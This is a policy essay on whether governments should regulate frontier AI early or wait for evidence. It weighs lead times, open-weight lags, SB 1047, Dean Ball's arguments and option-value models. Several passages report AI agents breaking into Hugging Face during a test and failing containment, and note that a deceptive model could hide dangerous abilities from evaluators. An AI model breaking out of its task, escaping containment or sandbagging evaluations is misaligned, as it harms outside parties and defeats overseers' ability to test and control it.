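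Toner was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, locking down model parameters and building in technical safeguards. She compared this to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needed less uranium each year. Inspectors could begin with enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that the real nuclear regime required a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium gave inspectors a physical bottleneck to control.

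Toner proposed instead using the time before a capability spreads to prepare for it. Against cyberattacks, she suggested a large programme to help operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, defensive tools built with the best available models, and plans for recovering from a major attack. Against biological attacks, she suggested screening orders for synthetic DNA, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. She said she was no expert in either field and offered these ideas as a sketch. Many of these measures are public health or infrastructure programmes that do not require a government to regulate AI developers.

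A government can lengthen the buffer at either end. It can delay wide availability, for instance by encouraging developers to keep new frontier models private for some months. It can also forecast a capability and start preparing before it appears. Toner argued that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its Deep Research system was close to giving such help.

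Anderljung had outlined a similar idea in his 2023 interview. He compared frontier developers to people exploring a minefield ahead of everyone else. They should find the mines and flag them, and regulation should keep the people behind them away from the flagged areas. Society should use that time to disarm the mines, since some people would eventually get past the flags. His licensing system was partly meant to create this gap between the best models and those anyone could use.

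### How long the buffer is

The lag between closed frontier models and open-weight ones is the most direct evidence of how long the buffer is. Anderljung guessed in 2023 that open models were about two years behind, and that the gap might grow a little. Later measurements of the lag are much shorter. Epoch AI put the average at three months in October 2025, using its index of general capability. For the period since January 2026, it found an average of four months.

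The lag is somewhat longer in cyber capabilities. AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On narrow cyber tasks, it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On longer simulated attacks, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3.

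These figures may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, another LessWrong essay, compared results on public and private tests and found that public tests underestimate the lag by almost a factor of two. Applying that correction to Epoch's general figure would turn four months into nearly eight. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cyber when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, later did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint British and American evaluation, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations.

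A lag measured in this way also gives only the age of the closed model that an open model has just matched. It cannot be used to predict how soon an open model will match a new closed model that is unusually far ahead of earlier ones.

A measure that only has to take effect before a capability becomes widely available gains B extra months, where B is the length of the buffer. The first generation it can be in time for is then number 1 + ⌈(L − r − B)/G⌉, or number 1 if L is at most r + B. In the earlier example, L = 24, r = 3 and G = 6. If B were 24 months, as Anderljung's guess implied, the measure would be in time for the next generation. With a buffer of four to seven months, it is in time only from the fourth generation. The "already too late" argument is therefore considerably stronger for measures against misuse than it would have been if his guess had held.

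Some defences can be ready within a few months. A software company, for example, can use a frontier model to find and repair flaws in its own products before attackers have an equally good model. But a new vaccine or a national stockpile takes longer than seven months, so a government has to start work on it before the capability appears. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the shorter gap between frontier and open-weight models leaves defenders less time to prepare. It also reports that the open models are much cheaper to run and that users can easily bypass their safeguards.

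Even a quick repair may come too late if users are slow to install it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Papadatos, a critic of open-sourcing dangerous capabilities, similarly argues in The Next Web that hospitals can't change their tactics within a week as ransomware crews can. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026.

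The buffer could also be shorter than the average lag, for instance because of theft. Toner also warned that someone might discover a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. The capability would then become widely available almost as soon as it appeared.

### Why a buffer does not help against loss of control

The buffer works against misuse because the developer has the capability for some time before the attacker does. If the danger is that a model acts against its developer's wishes, B is zero, because the model runs on the developer's computers from the beginning and the danger arrives with the capability. Toner excluded this risk from her argument. She wrote that people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of powerful tools, but none of adapting to machines smarter and more capable than they are.

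For this risk, the arrival date also comes before the public release. Suppose developers in the same example use each model internally for four months before releasing it. The generation due for release in three months has then already been in use for a month, so r is −1 and (24 + 1)/6 rounds up to 5. A 24-month regime would first catch the sixth generation, at the start of its internal use, rather than the fifth, at its release.

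An incident in July 2026 showed that a model can affect outsiders before its developer releases it. METR, which investigated the intrusion at Hugging Face, reported in August that OpenAI's agents had broken in during a test of their cyber skills. Nobody outside OpenAI needed access to the agents for this to happen. Hugging Face's defences still mattered, and better security elsewhere would limit what a runaway system could do. But a plan triggered by the capability becoming public would have started after the attack.

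Testing is also less dependable here. Anderljung noted in 2023 that a deceptive model would have a reason to hide its dangerous abilities from its evaluators. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* adds that very capable agents create unprecedented situations, in which earlier test results may no longer apply. A regulator may therefore be unable to tell when the danger has begun, so it has more reason to start early than it does with misuse.

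### The 2023 claim in hindsight

*Frontier AI Regulation* appeared in July 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model. In January 2024, two of its authors repeated its warning about the next generation of models and called the danger likely enough to justify targeted regulation. They were thinking especially of models trained with substantially more computing power than any before.

GPT-5 arrived 25 months after the paper. If a government had started setting up a regime in July 2023 and taken 24 months, it would have finished a month before OpenAI released GPT-5. In the formula, L was smaller than r, so the next generation was the first that the regime could have covered. Anyone who declared in July 2023 that it was already too late would have been wrong, although people who expected GPT-5 by early 2025 had good reason to fear that it was.

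It is harder to tell whether the next generation proved dangerous. Scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5. AISI reported that in 2025 it tested the first model that could complete cyber tasks normally requiring an expert with more than ten years of experience. It also found that models were increasingly able to give real-time support in the laboratory. These findings do not establish that GPT-5 or a rival could enable a catastrophe, but several developers' own tests had not ruled it out.

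The claim had looked weaker in the meantime. Leicht wrote in December 2024 that warnings about AI-assisted pathogens had given some decision-makers an exaggerated sense of urgency, and that safety advocates lost credibility when new evidence suggested the current risk was limited. The clearest jump in cyber capability came only with the models of April 2026. Because Anderljung included "maybe the generation after that", the prediction has held up better than one about a single generation would have.

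Few binding rules addressed catastrophic risk when GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025. The EU's duties for general-purpose models had taken effect five days earlier but were not yet enforceable. xAI had until August 2027 to comply for Grok 4 because it released the model on 9 July, before the duties took effect. In the United States, Biden's executive order on AI had been revoked and California's SB 53 was not yet law. That left general law and developers' own commitments, including those that seven companies had made to the White House in July 2023.

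Even if the Biden order had survived, it might have missed GPT-5. Its reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which no model had reached when Biden signed it. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about three times the figure for GPT-4 but below the threshold. Its equally speculative estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶, well above the threshold. The EU set its threshold for the most advanced models at 10²⁵, low enough to include both. Both governments were trying to define the next generation of models in advance, but GPT-5 probably exceeds only the EU's threshold.

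## What is the case for waiting until the danger is shown?

SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as Biden's order and made the choice between acting early and waiting a public dispute. Its supporters wanted rules for models that did not exist yet. The policy analyst Dean Ball thought the bill premature, and he developed his objections into the fullest argument yet for waiting to regulate frontier AI.

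### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than $100 million and more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It also covered some versions of these models that a developer had trained further at a cost of more than $10 million. Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm".

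The definition of critical harm set a high bar. It included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would have been a serious crime. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

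Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from January 2026, and the state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have had to assess whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

The legislature's findings described what "future development" in AI might make possible, including new weapons of mass destruction. The supporters' website, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said the covered models would be substantially more powerful than any that existed. Supporters wanted the state to act in 2024 because they expected that if it waited for a model able to cause such harm, events would already be out of control.

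### Why Newsom vetoed it

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, but in his veto message he agreed with the bill's author that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before protecting the public (Newsom, 2024). He also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

He objected mainly to how the bill chose its targets. Because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, he wrote, it could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became equally dangerous. He said the bill also ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, so a large model would face strict standards even when it performed basic functions. He wanted a solution informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI capabilities.

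The complaint about settings makes sense for a system that helps decide who gets a loan, because the danger comes from how the system is used. It makes less sense for biological weapons, because someone planning an attack could get help from the same general chatbot that other people use for recipes. The complaint about size was stronger. GPT-5 probably fell below both the bill's threshold and the identical one in Biden's order, so the law might not have covered the best-known model of 2025.

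### Ball's three conditions

Ball set out his argument in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, which he published in Hyperdimensional before the veto. Most supporters of SB 1047 agreed with him that the models of the day were not dangerous in the way they feared. The dispute was therefore about what would happen between the first dangerous model and the first law. He argued that waiting would fail only if three things were all true:

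1. Models leap from doing little harm to being able to cause catastrophic harm, on the scale described in SB 1047.
2. Those models are uncontrolled.
3. Policymakers remain indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

He found the leap the most believable of the three. The damage from a cyberattack depends more on the size and value of the target than on the attacker's skill, so a model that became just good enough to find weak but valuable targets could do a great deal of harm.

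For the second condition, Ball considered four routes. First, a frontier model might be open from the start, but someone would have to spend billions of dollars on a dangerous model and then give it away. Second, a company might control its closed model badly, but it can monitor how customers use the model and detect patterns in their attempts to get around the safeguards. Third, open developers such as Meta and Mistral might copy a closed model after it had proved dangerous, but they would have to be fanatics to release it with investors and the whole world watching. Fourth, a malicious actor might build its own model, but Ball thought only a state could easily afford to, and the threat of a lawsuit from California would not deter a hostile state.

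He thought the third condition was the least plausible. Governments had taken sweeping control of daily life within weeks during the COVID-19 pandemic. He wrote that the federal government could use the Defense Production Act to seize the computers and intellectual property of every frontier developer if it had to. California's legislature had already moved SB 1047, still pending when he wrote, far toward passage without any proof of danger, so he expected states to act if proof appeared.

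He also saw advantages in waiting. Legislators could fit a later bill to the risks that had appeared, and strong evidence would probably prompt action by the federal government, which he considered better placed than a state to regulate frontier AI. AI progress might also stall, as it had after earlier waves of enthusiasm. He feared that regulating AI on speculation would set a precedent for the other promising technologies he expected to follow.

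### Are all three conditions needed?

An argument of this form can make a risk look small, because the chance that several things all happen is lower than the chance of each one. If each of Ball's four routes to an uncontrolled model has an independent one in ten chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If a leap has a 50% chance and indifference a 20% chance, the chance that all three conditions are true is 0.50 × 0.34 × 0.20, or about 3%.

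The numbers are invented, but the total depends heavily on how the third condition is worded. If the condition is that no effective rule is ready in time, and the chance of that is 60%, the total rises to about 10%. Even a government that cares a great deal can be slow. Of the regimes built so far, California's took 12 months from the introduction of the bill to the first duties, which fits inside Ball's window, but New York's took 21 months and the EU's took 51.

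The first condition is also stricter than necessary, because a steady rise in capability can outpace a legislature as a leap does if it is fast enough. Suppose tests give a clear warning when models can complete cyber tasks of a certain length, and serious danger begins with tasks eight times as long. If the length doubles every eight months, a government has 24 months to respond. If it doubles every four months, the government has 12, and only California's regime would have been ready. If the chance of either a leap or a rise that fast is 80%, the total becomes about 17%.

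Ball also assumed that the evidence would come before the harm. If the first clear proof is a successful attack, even a government that passes a law within a month has failed to prevent that attack. His pandemic example has this weakness, since governments imposed controls within weeks but the virus was already spreading. His argument is much stronger for harms that build up over years, because a fast reaction can then prevent most of the damage.

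Emergency powers may also be less useful than Ball suggested in 2024. By May 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly planning to vet frontier models before release, and Ball discussed why the executive branch lacked clear legal authority to do so on the Scaling Laws podcast episode *An "FDA for AI" at the White House?* (2026).

### The first two conditions in 2025 and 2026

Cyber capability is the best test of the first condition because AISI has measured it repeatedly. It rose quickly but in visible steps through 2025, then jumped in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

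This was a leap, but it did not start from what Ball had called "no harm at all". Earlier results had shown that models were getting better at hacking, though not that two of them would improve so much at once. No catastrophe followed. The condition was partly met, in the field where Ball had thought it most believable.

On the second condition, he was right about his first route. The strongest models stayed closed, although Mark Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that he expected Meta's open Llama models to lead the frontier by the end of 2025. But other open developers followed within months, including Z.ai with GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI with Kimi K3. Neither company had to be fanatical to do this, because each released a model somewhat behind the frontier when nobody had shown that such a model could cause a catastrophe. Both are Chinese, so a Californian law might not have stopped them.

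Closed developers also had trouble controlling their own models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI itself disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, all within a few weeks, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Ball had been thinking of malicious customers, whom a company can detect and cut off. But the agents in the Hugging Face break-in were taking part in OpenAI's own test, so OpenAI had no customer to cut off.

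These failures caused far less than $500 million in damage, and their disclosure gave policymakers the sort of evidence Ball wanted them to wait for. They still weaken his case, because he had treated loss of control by a closed developer as unlikely, and within two years it had happened at several organisations.

### Does slow adoption leave time?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a different reason to expect that there will be time to respond. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products and from adopting those products. Methods may improve in months, but organisations have to change their routines, training and rules before they can use the new methods, and they change most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor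 expect AI to transform the economy on a similar timescale. They advise governments to build resilience and reduce uncertainty rather than restrict development because of speculative risks.

Ball made a related point to 80,000 Hours about scenarios in which AI takes over the world overnight. He said that connecting military equipment to a common system would take 15 to 20 years or more, and that the United States has nuclear submarines it does not plan to retire until the 2050s.

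Slow adoption is good protection against accidents in hospitals or power stations, since a model cannot make a fatal mistake in a control room that has not installed it, but it does little to prevent misuse. Criminal groups have no procurement rules to slow them down, and one group may be enough to cause severe harm. The organisations that adopt slowly are often the ones that need to defend themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers, and that many defences are best placed outside the model, such as email filters that catch fraudulent messages. That works if the defences are in place before the attacks, which again depends on how long they take to prepare.

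### The danger of locking in a mistake

By his 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in September 2025 and published that December, Ball had come to put more weight on how hard it is to undo a bad rule. "Regulation invites path dependency," he said, meaning that early choices limit later ones. Wiblin's summary of the interview, in *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (2025), divides the danger into choosing the wrong problems, tools and institutions.

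Early rules might target the wrong problem by guarding against a model that turns against people, when the greater danger is that a few AI companies become overwhelmingly powerful. Ball thought that open models might spread that power more widely. If so, rules that discouraged them would make the greater danger worse. He admitted that he might have this backwards and that open models could turn out to be terrible. He argued that nobody knew enough yet to make an ambitious choice either way.

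The design of future models is just as uncertain. Ball expected developers to build systems that learn new skills on the job, but did not know how they would do it. They might give a model a much larger working memory, which would leave the task of governing it largely unchanged. Or they might let the model alter its own parameters as it works, so that the system in use would gradually drift away from the version its developer tested. A law written for one of these designs might be useless for the other.

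His example of a wrong tool was the compute threshold. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed that frontier laws cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Ball suggested identifying these companies by their research and development spending, which they already track carefully because it is tax-deductible and which they have more reason to overstate than to hide. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, which discusses one of Ball's later posts, Stout (2026) similarly asks whether a proposed rule targets the point where the risk arises or everything called AI.

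The history of the threshold partly supports him. It was copied from Biden's order into SB 1047 and then into SB 53, which became law with the threshold still in it despite what Ball called his best efforts to remove it. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the number of operations from 2027, so its drafters expected the figure to go out of date. But the $100 million minimum would have stayed in the statute, rising only with inflation, even if developers learned to build dangerous models for less.

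Ball expected that professions fearing for their jobs would capture any central AI regulator, and he cited laws restricting AI in mental health care as an early sign. He also expected highly capable AI to change government itself, so he questioned extending ageing agencies to govern the technology that would transform them.

### A law for digital tape

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 shows how quickly technology can overtake a rule. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the music industry saw digital audio tape recorders as a threat to its existence in the late 1980s because they let ordinary buyers make nearly perfect copies of music. *Digital Music Wars* (2000) describes the act as an attempt at a compromise that would profit both the electronics and recording industries. It required makers of digital recorders and blank media to pay royalties, and it required the recorders to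 include controls on copying.

Few people bought the recorders, so the royalties were low. Then MP3 music files appeared, which were small enough to store and move easily. In 1998 the recording industry sued Diamond Multimedia, which sold a portable MP3 player called the Rio, but a federal appeals court held that the Rio was not a digital recorder as the act defined one. Diamond therefore owed no royalties and did not have to add copying controls. According to *RIAA v. Diamond*, an article on the case, the technology the drafters had in mind included digital audio tape and similar formats.

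The act is a better example of a narrow rule than of an early one. Congress acted when the recorders were already on sale, and it still wrote a law for the wrong device. The mistake also did fairly little harm, because a law that missed MP3 players did little to hold them back. Ball fears a rule that stays in force after the reasons for it have gone, which is a worse failure than a definition too narrow to matter. Both failures are good reasons to define a law's scope by the danger it addresses and to let someone revise it.

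### Inaction can also be locked in

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses path dependency to argue the other way. Newsom asked for the report in the month of his veto, and a group of academics and policy experts completed it in June 2025. They point out that engineers designed the internet's basic protocols for a small community of users who trusted each other. One early warning was a 1976 article that counted 339 computer crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and suggested ways to improve security. Policymakers mostly responded to individual incidents, and by the time the network had become commercial, its weaknesses were very hard to remove.

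A government's decision to do nothing may also be difficult to reverse, because companies build products and customers come to depend on them under whatever rules exist, including none. Ball's objection still applies to a detailed rule about an unfamiliar technology, but it does not establish that waiting keeps every option open.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, replied that the technology would keep changing, so its shape would never be clear. He suggested that rather than wait, a government could introduce rules a little early, see how they worked and improve them each year, as a software company does with its products. He conceded that governments are not very good at this and tend to leave rules alone once they have made them. How well the approach works depends on whether the law requires regular review and gives someone the power to change it.

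Ball's case for waiting is mainly a case against licences, bans and detailed technical duties. He did support early work on encryption that quantum computers cannot break, because mathematicians know what the threat is and how to meet it. He also supported early work on biosecurity and cyberdefence, though he thought those problems were less clearly defined. He favoured transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers because they would help in almost any future.

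### How Ball's view changed

Ball changed his mind about legislation within about a year, mostly for the reason he had said should change it. He strongly opposed the first version of SB 1047 but only moderately opposed the last, after amendments he thought productive. About a month after those amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. After using o1, he concluded that superhuman coding, or at least superhuman mathematics, was well within sight. He also credited conversations with the bill's supporters. In 2025 he supported SB 53, which required less of developers.

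He believed that the delay had done little harm, since there had been no catastrophe that SB 1047 would have prevented. There had been none by September 2025, but this is weak evidence for his view because the bill's supporters had been worried about later models. His own change of mind also shows how quickly the case for waiting can stop holding. One release changed his assessment within weeks, while SB 53 took effect 15 months after the veto.

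In May 2026, after Mythos, Hyperdimensional's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* said that policymakers had probably stopped denying the problem, that panic was now a real risk, and that the hard part was avoiding both overreaction and underreaction. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, on what it calls a new era in AI governance, begins with an imaginary country that has a large drug industry but no drug regulator. A company there warns that its new cancer cure is lethal at a slightly higher dose, and decides for itself to restrict who can have it.

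Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a frontier AI policy team, as he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He made his 2024 and 2025 arguments before he took the job, but readers of his later work should keep in mind that his employer has an interest in the rules.

### What counts as evidence

Rishi Bommasani and co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that rules should rest on a scientific understanding of AI's risks and how to reduce them, and that this understanding was still poor. They called for research into marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also called for more transparency from developers and a plan, prepared in advance, that would match possible findings to policy responses.

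In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell respond to some of the enthusiasm for this approach. They value evidence but warn that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence. Casper and his colleagues argue that if governments want policy to follow evidence, their first rules should make developers produce it, for example by requiring them to document their models and report incidents.

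The California working group, which had Bommasani as one of its two lead writers, counted modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and comparison with historical cases as evidence, along with harms already observed. It noted that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would do enormous damage. Researchers at ExxonMobil had modelled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

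Both examples rest on well-tested physics, and AI has nothing comparable. The working group itself wrote that the science of evaluating AI was immature. It also found that experts drew different conclusions from the same partial evidence, with some expecting society-wide harm within months and others thinking it decades away. Counting predictions as evidence lets a government act before harm occurs, but the government still has to judge how much weight each prediction deserves. A forecast based on repeated measurements, such as AISI's cyber results, deserves more weight than one based on a general expectation that capable systems will be dangerous.

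Evidence also accumulated quickly after the veto, much of it from developers. In February 2025 Anthropic reported a substantial probability that its next model would need the stronger safeguards it reserved for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. In April OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early warning threshold for cyberattacks. The companies had chosen the tests and judged the results themselves, so a government that wanted to rely on their findings needed some way to check them.

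The working group therefore recommended that the state require developers to publish more, give outside researchers access and report harmful incidents, although it took no position on any particular bill. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted the evidence dilemma in its analysis of SB 53. The law that followed requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it does not include SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Even if a developer's report convinced legislators that its next model was dangerous, they would have to pass another law before the state could forbid the release on that ground.

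## How should acting now be weighed against waiting to learn more?

A legislature that waits for a developer's report before passing a stricter law is betting that it will still have time to act on what it learns. Economists have studied this kind of bet since the 1970s, mostly in decisions about land and pollution. Their work helps identify which guesses matter most in deciding whether governments should regulate frontier AI early, but it cannot settle the question, because nobody knows how likely or how severe the dangers are.

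### What it is worth to keep a choice open

The idea of option value comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and from a similar analysis the French economist Claude Henry published the same year. Arrow and Fisher considered a decision to develop land irreversibly when people would later know more about the consequences.

Suppose a dam in an unspoilt valley would be worth 100. Left alone, the valley will be worth either 40 or 140, with equal chances, so its expected value is 90. A government that has to decide today should build the dam. But if a study will reveal the valley's value next year, the government can wait, build if the value is 40, and leave the valley alone if it is 140. The expected value of waiting is (100 + 140)/2, or 120. That is 20 more than the government gets by building today, so it should wait unless a year without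 the dam would lose more than 20.

Option value is this gain from being able to choose after learning more. The government in the example has it even though it only compares averages, so it doesn't depend on being cautious. The OECD calls it quasi-option value and explains that it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If the government could restore the valley, it could build now and correct a mistake later. If no study were coming and the government waited, it would face the same decision next year, having lost a year's use of the dam.

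### Irreversible harm and irreversible rules

Supporters and opponents of early AI regulation can both appeal to option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open. Once a developer publishes the parameters of a dangerous model, nobody can recall the copies, so a government that delays the release can still decide later whether to allow it. But regulation is also hard to undo. Companies cannot recover what they spend on compliance, patients cannot regain the years they lose when a rule delays a new drug, and legislatures are slow to repeal laws. A government that waits to legislate therefore keeps a choice open too.

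Pollution policy involves the same trade-off. Waiting to regulate may save power companies from spending money they can't recover on chimney scrubbers if the smoke proves harmless, but acid rain may meanwhile kill lakes that never recover. Neither consideration automatically outweighs the other. In AI policy, a mistaken law is much easier to undo than an epidemic, but it is probably also much more likely. A government has to compare how likely each mistake is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm could be undone.

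In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) used option value to argue against early AI bills. In finance, a real option is a company's right, but not its obligation, to make an investment later. Rinehart argued that regulators hold a similar option because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve, and that they should treat the flexibility they lose by acting as a drawback of a new rule. He thought that waiting is often the best response when technology advances faster than the law.

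Rinehart takes into account that rules can be irreversible, but not that harm can be too. A regulator's option to act, like a company's option to invest, is valuable only while the opportunity lasts. An agency that holds its authority in reserve until after an epidemic can no longer use it to prevent that epidemic.

He answered critics who think the risks are too high to wait by pointing to existing tools, including consumer protection law, product recalls, discrimination cases and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI. He wanted the federal government rather than the states to deal with speculative risks, and he wrote that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". But an official who wanted to stop the release of a dangerous model would have to stretch federal powers that Congress granted for other purposes, and a court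 might not allow it. Detection helps only if the government can then act before the harm occurs. Detection also depends on developers reporting their results or an agency running tests, and either may require a new law.

The argument for waiting is much stronger for a bill on hiring software. If the software proves unfair, the employer can replace it and a court can order compensation for the applicants, so a state that waited can still repair most of the damage.

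### A worked example

Suppose a dangerous capability has a probability of 0.1 of appearing and would cost society 1,000 if nothing stopped it. A regime costs 30, including the benefits of AI that people forgo because of it, and prevents the whole loss. The government can pay the 30 now, or it can wait for a warning that comes only if the danger is real. Let q be the chance that it can still build the regime after the warning and before the harm. The expected cost of waiting is

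0.1 × [30q + 1,000(1 − q)] = 100 − 97q.

If the government is certain to be in time, q is 1 and waiting costs only 3, because nine times out of ten the government never needs the regime. The option to wait is then worth 27. If the government is certain to be late, q is 0 and waiting costs 100. Waiting beats acting now only if q is above 70/97, or about 0.72.

Lead time affects the calculation through q. If the warning comes 18 months before the harm, a government with California's lead time of 12 months will be ready, but one with New York's 21 months will not.

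The government's third choice is to spend 5 now on capacity, such as expert staff and access to information, so that it can build the regime faster if a warning comes. The table gives the expected cost of each choice.

| Choice | Chance q of being in time | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | Not needed | 30 |
| Wait | 0.5 | 51.5 |
| Spend 5 on capacity, then wait | 0.7 | 37.1 |
| Spend 5 on capacity, then wait | 0.9 | 17.7 |

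If spending on capacity raises q from 0.5 to 0.9, it is the best choice by a wide margin. If it raises q only to 0.7, acting now is better. Building capacity is better than simply waiting if it raises q by more than about 0.05, but it is better than acting now only if q ends up above about 0.77. It is therefore easier to justify to someone who wants to do nothing than to someone who wants rules immediately.

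The result depends heavily on how likely the danger is. If its probability is 3%, waiting is never worse than acting now, even if the government is certain to be late. At 5%, waiting makes sense only if the government has more than a 41% chance of being in time, and at 20% that chance has to exceed 88%. Two people who agree about everything else can therefore disagree about timing because one thinks the danger is four times as likely. A larger loss also raises the required chance. If the loss were 10,000 instead of 1,000 and the probability of the danger were still 10%, waiting would make sense only if the government had at least a 97% chance of being in time.

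### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that an early regime works as well as a late one, which Dean Ball doubted. Suppose instead that a regime designed before the danger appears prevents 70% of the loss, while one designed after the warning prevents all of it. Acting now then costs 60 in total (30 plus 30% of the expected loss of 100), so waiting is better whenever q is above 0.41.

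It also assumes that the government pays the full 30 even if no danger appears. If the government could repeal the regime in that case and recover half the cost, acting now would cost 30 − 0.9 × 15, or 16.5, and waiting would be better only if q were above 0.86. A rule that expires unless the legislature renews it is therefore worth more than the same rule without an end date, if legislators do not renew it out of habit.

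Warnings are less reliable than in the example. If only 80% of real dangers produce a warning, q cannot be higher than 0.8, however quickly the government works. There may also be false alarms, which lead the government to build a regime it does not need.

Finally, q may fall while the government waits. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes regulating a new industry as a race between policymakers learning what rules the industry needs and the industry gaining the political power to block them. That power depends on how many votes the industry can deliver through its workers and suppliers, how much money it has, how sympathetic the public is, and where its voters live. As a warning, Callander cites the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

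Suppose q starts at 0.8. The loss from waiting is then 22.4, and waiting is the better choice. If q falls by 0.05 a year, the loss from waiting rises to 32.1 after two years, and acting is now the better choice. A government that decides to wait should therefore repeat the comparison regularly. Callander also suggests giving an agency authority over AI before anyone knows what the rules should be, because an independent agency is harder for an industry to pressure than a legislature is. He admits that the industry might capture the agency.

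All these calculations treat a guaranteed cost of 100 as equal to a one in ten chance of losing 1,000. They also ignore when the costs fall, though organisations often discount later costs heavily, and they assume that the government will learn more while it waits.

### When knowledge comes with time

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed "independent learning", meaning that information about the land would arrive whether or not anyone developed it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make the same assumption about AI.

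In their model, every sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. In a disaster, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, which is greater the more capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back to the old one. Nobody knows at the outset whether there will be a disaster, but each year without one makes it less likely that one is coming.

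A planner who cares about the whole economy compares what a sector gains by using the new technology today with what it might lose. In the simplest case, where the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should adopt it if

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the new technology's output, Q_N, minus the old technology's output, Q_O. On the right side, μ is the current belief that a disaster will come, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket contains what a sector that cannot switch back would permanently lose, which is its old output plus the amount by which damage exceeds its new output. Damage is δ times the new output, ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

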